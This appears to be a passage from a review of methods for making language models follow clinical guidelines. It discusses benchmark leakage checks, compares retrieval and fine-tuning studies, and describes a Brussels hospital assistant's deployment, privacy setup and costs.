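As expected, training on the test itself brought the score close to 100%. The second row is more relevant to guideline studies, because MMLU's training set contains no test questions, only similar ones from other exams. Training on it still added almost nine points. Some of that gain may be real learning, but it was narrow, since the same training lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 13.0% to 2.4%. If one model was trained on such questions and another has never seen them, their scores are therefore weak evidence of which is better in general.

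Li and Flanigan looked for accidental leakage by testing 12 models on 16 classification datasets and checking whether each model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models were much more likely to beat this baseline on datasets released before their training data was collected. On datasets that could not have leaked, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. The newer datasets were not harder for models fine-tuned on them, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

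Both studies used models that are now very old. Current models can do many tasks that were not in their training data, but medical tests still show a gap. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,407 case reports published in the first half of 2025, and they plan to update the test twice a year. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases published before its training data ended and nearly ten points lower on later ones.

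Some of this gap may reflect outdated knowledge rather than leakage, because medicine changes after a model is trained. Any leaked material would mostly be the case reports, since the multiple-choice questions were new. OpenAI's o3 wrote those questions and was also among the highest-scoring models, which may be another effect of the questions and answers having the same author.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four base models, meaning models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer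 exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a mathematics test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, almost none of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points.

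The 16.6-point drop does not measure how much ERNIE gained from leakage, because the model could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them. But exact matching misses items that a model remembers in different words. None of the 20 benchmarks tests adherence to clinical guidelines, so the study shows that leakage on this scale occurs, but not how common it is in medical tests.

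When researchers compare methods on a single model, test questions that leaked into its original training data can shrink a method's measured benefit instead of inflating it. Suppose the model has memorised 40 of 100 test answers, and retrieval raises its accuracy on the other 60 from 50% to 70%. Its total score rises from 70 to 82, so a true gain of 20 points appears as 12. In-context examples could be an exception. The models in the November study recited test items after seeing solved examples in the benchmark's format, so such examples might also help a model recall answers it would not otherwise have produced.

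### Checks and what they miss

No single check covers all these routes.

| Check | Guards against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split by recommendation | Other questions about the same rule | Related rules, shared writing style |
| Split by guideline | Repetition within one document | The same advice in another document |
| Split by patient | One patient's records on both sides | Shared rules, local habits |
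| Split by date | Test items in the original training data | Old advice in new documents |
| Near-duplicate search | Copies and light rewording | Different questions about one rule |
| Questions with changed answers | Answers remembered from an older edition | Leaks of the new answer |

Developers should split by recommendation before anyone writes questions, because it is hard to work out afterwards which recommendation each question depends on. If the system is meant to handle new guidelines, they have to split by guideline instead. All editions of a guideline, and guidelines on the same condition from other organizations, should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model could train on American advice about hepatitis C and be tested on nearly identical European advice.

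Of these splits, only a split by date addresses the model's original training data. It works only if we know when that data ends and the test material is actually new. Tan and colleagues found that some recommendations in recent guidelines repeated earlier editions. A test based on dates also becomes less reliable as newer models are trained. *LiveClin*'s cases from early 2025 were new to the models of that time, but a model trained in 2026 may have them in its training data.

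Searching for near-duplicates is easy, but it can remove useful test questions. A woman with an eGFR of 29 and the same woman with an eGFR of 30 have almost identical descriptions but different correct treatments. Such pairs are among the best tests of whether a model applies a threshold, so developers should review close matches by hand instead of deleting them automatically. Exact matching also produces false positives. The November study flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a language test, for all four models, but that test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a match may not mean that a model has seen the item.

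Finding no leaked questions is also weak evidence that none leaked. Li and Flanigan point out that searching the training data, or getting a model to recite it, gives few false positives but misses many leaks. Comparing results by date catches more leaks but can't separate leakage from other changes over time.

Questions whose answers changed in a guideline update are especially useful for comparing methods. If an update raises the eGFR threshold from 30 to 45, a model that relies on the old rule will choose the wrong drug for a patient with an eGFR of 38. The same kind of failure occurs in programming tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1 by Schaeffer and Räuker. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the test's hidden files. When the auditors changed the instructions to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the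 old one.

The November study also tested two models on 89 programming tasks, both in their original form and with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder. A guideline test can reduce that problem by including patients for whom the old and new rules give the same answer. If a model does well on patients with an eGFR of 24 or 61 but fails on those from 30 to 44, it is probably still using the old threshold.

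An update changes only some recommendations, and these may not be typical of the rest. The check also stops working once the new answers appear in the examples or the training data, so developers need to write these questions soon after an update and keep them out of both.

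## How the cases compare: task, model, guideline changes and cost

Leakage can inflate a method's score, but it doesn't explain why retrieval did best in one study and fine-tuning in another. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and source texts, which the table compares. The table includes BRIDGE, the test of 95 models on clinical text, as the broadest evidence on in-context examples.

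| Study and task | Model (billions of weights) | Methods compared | What it measured | Best method | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresevic and colleagues: hepatitis C questions | GPT-4 Turbo (undisclosed) | Whole guideline in several formats, then examples | Accuracy, marked by experts | Reformatted guideline with instructions | Good for formats; examples had no room to help |
| Giuffrè and colleagues: hepatitis C questions and treatment | GPT-4 Turbo (undisclosed) | Retrieval, fine-tuning | Accuracy and choice of drugs | Retrieval of ten paragraphs | Tuned search against default training |
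| Vollmer and colleagues: oral cancer questions | 24 to 685, and GPT-5 | Baseline, retrieval | Accuracy, rated by a judge model | Retrieval, mainly in weaker models | Good: same model and instructions |
| Staniek and colleagues: intensive-care scores | 8 fine-tuned, up to 70 prompted | Fine-tuning, rules with one example | Correct calculations | Fine-tuning | Prompted models could not run code |
| Shen and colleagues: four benchmarks | 4 and 9 | Retrieval, examples, fine-tuning | Mostly diagnosis | Fine-tuning on executable rules | Weak for retrieval: basic search, few relevant passages |
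| Shen and colleagues: held-out guidelines | 9 | Two kinds of fine-tuning, both with the passage | Recommended action | Fine-tuning on executable rules | Good, but a model wrote the answer key |
| Prabha and colleagues: postoperative advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash (undisclosed) | Retrieval, fine-tuning, combined | Accuracy, marked by experts | Combined, by a small margin | Baseline lacked the others' instructions |
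| Ahrens and colleagues: electrocardiography | 8 and 70 | Retrieval, fine-tuning | Four measures | Depends on the measure | Multiple-choice test resembled training data |
| BRIDGE: clinical text | 95 models | Baseline, five examples | Benchmark scores | Examples, in 91 models | Gains partly reflect format |
| Tan and colleagues: conversations | 4 to 32, and larger models | Baseline only | Adherence in the next reply | None | No comparison of methods |

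### Why different methods led

Guideline text helped most when a passage or two contained the answer, as in the hepatitis C and oral cancer questions. In the intensive-care study, the prompted models already had the rules but made mistakes applying them, which more text would not have fixed. Staniek and colleagues also chose only rules that a program can calculate, excluding guidelines that rest on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms. Their result supports fine-tuning for long numerical rules, where ordinary code is a strong alternative, but not for treatment guidelines in general.

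The strength of the model matters too. In the oral cancer study, retrieval added the most accuracy to the weaker models. After fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues' four-billion-parameter MedGuideX model averaged 55.2% on the four benchmarks, ahead of the untrained nine-billion-parameter model's 53.3%. But small models do not always gain more, since the same training added 5.6 points to the larger model and only 3.9 to the smaller one. GPT-5 averaged 65.3% on these benchmarks without the guideline training, compared with 58.9% for the trained nine-billion-parameter model. A hospital that is free to use a stronger model should test it before adapting a weaker one.

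Differences in how the text was prepared may explain some of the disagreement about retrieval. In the first hepatitis C experiment, tidying the guideline helped about as much as supplying it. Giuffrè and colleagues then used this tidied text for retrieval, while the retrieval system that MedGuideX outperformed truncated its passages.

Hospital documents can be much messier. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels that keeps its procedures and local guidelines mostly as complex PDF and Word files in French. Standard software indexed the files but did not extract their many images and tables. The team did little to improve this because it considered the collection incomplete and secondary in clinical practice. The assistant therefore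 can't retrieve a dosing rule that appears only in one of those tables.

Fine-tuning also had an advantage in several studies because the test covered rules or documents from the training data. A retrieval system can use an unfamiliar guideline as soon as someone adds it to the collection. MedGuideX improved on held-out guidelines, but it had the relevant passage in its prompt. Bhatt and Zitnik reward a model for following plausible paths through a guideline and report gains on benchmarks outside their training domain. But their training data come mainly from cancer guidelines, and they leave evaluation by clinicians to future work. They also found that adherence and answer correctness behaved as distinct training objectives, so the most accurate method in the table may not follow guidelines best.

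These four differences fit the results, but they tend to occur together. The intensive-care experiment, for example, used a small fine-tuned model and long rules that it had already been trained on. None of the studies varied all four separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

### What the 2026 systematic review adds

Patel and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2026 and included 35, of which 17 covered retrieval, seven fine-tuning and 11 combined systems. They recommend fine-tuning for narrow classification tasks, retrieval for questions that depend on a guideline, and combined systems for complex tasks, especially those that also involve images.

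The individual results show why they could not pool the scores:

- A fine-tuned model detected cancer from DNA fragments in blood with an AUROC of 0.912. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with cancer above one without it.
- A retrieval system agreed with guidelines on testing for prostate-specific antigen, a marker of prostate cancer, in 95.5% of cases. Junior clinicians scored 74.1% when they could consult reference material.
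- A combined system distinguished strokes from other conditions in 99.0% of cases from its own hospital, but in 95.5% and 79.1% of cases from two other groups of patients.

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning. The studies also used different models and kinds of evaluation, so Patel and colleagues summarised the results in words instead of calculating a combined effect.

Their recommendations therefore rest mostly on comparisons between different studies and tasks. Fine-tuning did well at detecting cancer from blood samples, but that doesn't show whether it would beat retrieval at following a treatment guideline. The evidence on combined systems is especially hard to interpret because many of these systems also used structured prompts or image analysis. Collaco and colleagues found only seven healthcare studies by December 2025 that explicitly combined retrieval and fine-tuning.

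The review supports the point about source text, because narrow, well-curated collections worked better than broad ones for guideline questions. The stroke system's drop to 79.1% also suggests that success at one hospital may not carry over to another.

Prompt wording also makes the methods harder to compare. In one study in the review, telling seven models to act as experts raised their average accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% on a guideline about preventing heart infections after dental work. That gain is larger than many of the differences between retrieval and fine-tuning, so if each method is given a different prompt, the difference in their results may be partly due to the prompts.

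Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias, nine at unclear risk and one at low risk. The main problems were too little testing on outside data, poor checks of whether predicted probabilities matched real outcomes, and incomplete reporting. Twenty-two of the studies were computer benchmarks, and only four were prospective, all small proofs of concept. The review can help readers choose which methods to try on a task, but not predict how much a hospital would gain.

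### Updating a guideline and tracing an answer

Retrieval is the easiest method to update, but its answers are only as current as the documents it searches. Prabha and colleagues gathered their postoperative material in April 2025 and published their results in July 2026. A hospital that copied the collection when the paper came out would have started with text at least 15 months old. Saint-Luc searches a local copy of selected medical literature, which protects privacy but requires someone to keep the copy current.

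Staff must also remove superseded text. Labelling every chunk with its guideline and edition helps them withdraw an old edition completely, including any tables they converted to lists and any solved examples based on it. Some old text must be kept, such as a patient's earlier records. The Saint-Luc assistant therefore gives the model the recording date of each allergy, condition and medicine so that it can flag outdated entries. Griot and colleagues do not report how reliably it does so.

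Staff have to test a fine-tuned model again after retraining it. Saint-Luc checks each new or fine-tuned model on MedQA's exam questions and on its own standard tasks. Selected doctors then use the model for a fixed period before the hospital releases it to everyone. MedQA scores don't measure whether the model applies a revised threshold, so the hospital's own tasks would have to test that. They should also cover unrelated advice, since training can introduce new errors. MedGuideX's training corrected 110 of the nine-billion-parameter model's exam answers but made 22 correct ones wrong.

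Retrieval also makes answers easier to trace. The Saint-Luc assistant lists the documents it used with each answer, and doctors can open external sources inside the patient-record software. This is safer than relying on the model to cite its sources, which the models in the oral cancer study did not always do. But the list doesn't show which sentence supports which claim, or whether the answer represents that sentence correctly.

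A hospital using a fine-tuned model without retrieval can record which version produced an answer, as Saint-Luc does for all its models. It can then trace the answer to a set of training data, but not to the guideline passage behind a particular recommendation.

### Patient privacy and local hosting

Guidelines are usually public, but a question about a patient may contain confidential information. Retrieval and fine-tuning can both run on a hospital's own computers, so privacy is not a reason to choose one over the other. Privacy mainly limits which models a hospital can use, because the strongest commercial models are available only through their developers' or partners' services.

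Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, an open model, on its own server. Patient data stay inside the hospital's network, and the assistant can read only the records its user is already allowed to open. The hospital stores its internal procedures, but no patient data, on a private Microsoft cloud service. It also had to assess the data-protection risks and notify the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant is a medical device developed in-house. A hospital that builds its own system takes on this work whichever method it chooses.

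Fine-tuning raises a further privacy question when the training examples come from real patients, as they did in the intensive-care study. Training on guideline text or invented patients avoids this problem. Retrieval can also improve a local model without training on patient data. Patel and colleagues cite a radiology study in which retrieval reduced a locally run model's hallucinations from 8% to 0%.

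### What an answer and an update cost

Griot and colleagues report that, at 2025 prices, Saint-Luc's server with eight Nvidia H200 processors costs $400,000 and hardware that can run smaller models costs less than $50,000. The calculation below counts the full hardware cost toward the assistant, assumes that either system lasts four years, and leaves out electricity, software and staff.

Users sent 20,225 messages in the 159 days from 8 May to 13 October 2025, a rate of about 46,400 a year. The retraining cost estimate uses MedGuideX's 49 hours on eight processors and assumes those processors were comparable to Saint-Luc's. Spread over four years, the large server's $400,000 cost comes to $400,000 / 35,040 hours ≈ $11.42 an hour.

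| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One message, large server | $100,000 a year / 46,400 | $2.16 |
| One message, cheaper hardware | $12,500 a year / 46,400 | $0.27 |
| One retraining run | 49 × $11.42 | $560 |
| Yearly retraining, per message | $560 / 46,400 | $0.01 |
| Monthly retraining, per message | 12 × $560 / 46,400 | $0.14 |

Server size affects the cost far more than the choice between retrieval and fine-tuning. Saint-Luc's server can handle about two requests a second but received one message every 11 minutes on average. Even if each message needs several requests, retrieval's longer prompts would rarely require more hardware. The actual cost per message is lower than $2.16 because the hospital also uses the server for medical coding and research.

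Retraining Qwen3-235B would cost more than $560, which is the figure for a model with nine billion weights. Expert time could still be the larger expense. At an assumed $100 an hour, a specialist who spends eight hours checking an update costs $800. Both methods need such checks, but a retrained model needs broader ones because any of its answers may have changed.

Retrieval can cost more than fine-tuning on a commercial service that charges by the token. The postoperative system put up to 41,000 tokens of retrieved text in each prompt, so 22 answers could use as many tokens as both rounds of fine-tuning in the hepatitis C study. If a training token cost ten times as much as a prompt token, retrieval would cost more after about 220 answers, or less than two days of messages at Saint-Luc. Retrieving fewer or shorter passages would delay that point. A provider may also charge more to run a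 fine-tuned model, and combining the two methods adds the cost of training to that of the longer prompts.

### What hospital use shows about adherence

Saint-Luc first tested its assistant with 28 senior physicians for a month, then opened it to doctors, nurses and students across the hospital. Over the next five months, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week. This regular use is good evidence that a retrieval system can become part of ordinary hospital work.

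It is not evidence that the assistant's advice follows guidelines. Griot and colleagues set out to study adoption and deliberately did not measure clinical outcomes or time savings. Most conversations also had another purpose:

| Purpose | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Clinical decision support | 11.0% |
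| Other | 5.0% |

Even these shares are approximate, because Qwen3-235B classified each conversation during the pilot from only its title and the user's first message. A conversation that began as a request for a summary could later have turned to treatment.

User ratings don't reliably show whether the assistant's answers followed guidelines. Users rated fewer than 1% of its replies, and 100 of the 190 ratings were negative. People may mostly rate answers that annoy or impress them, so the proportion of bad answers overall could be different. A doctor may also fail to notice that an answer departs from a guideline. An assistant that is good at finding information may still give the wrong advice, just as every model in Tan and colleagues' benchmark recognised more recommendations than it followed.

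A few comments from the pilot describe this kind of error. One doctor wrote that when the assistant calculated a bleeding risk score, it found the patient's data but did not recognise that one item refers to active bleeding. Another wrote that it seemed to confuse preventive and therapeutic doses of blood thinners. These comments show that such mistakes occur in practice, but not how often.

Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations. To measure adherence, experts would have to identify the guideline that applied to each patient, check the assistant's advice against it, and record whether the doctor followed that advice. If they reviewed a random 200 of the 1,643 decision-support conversations and found adherence in 80%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Comparing retrieval with another method would also require similar patients whose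 doctors used that method.
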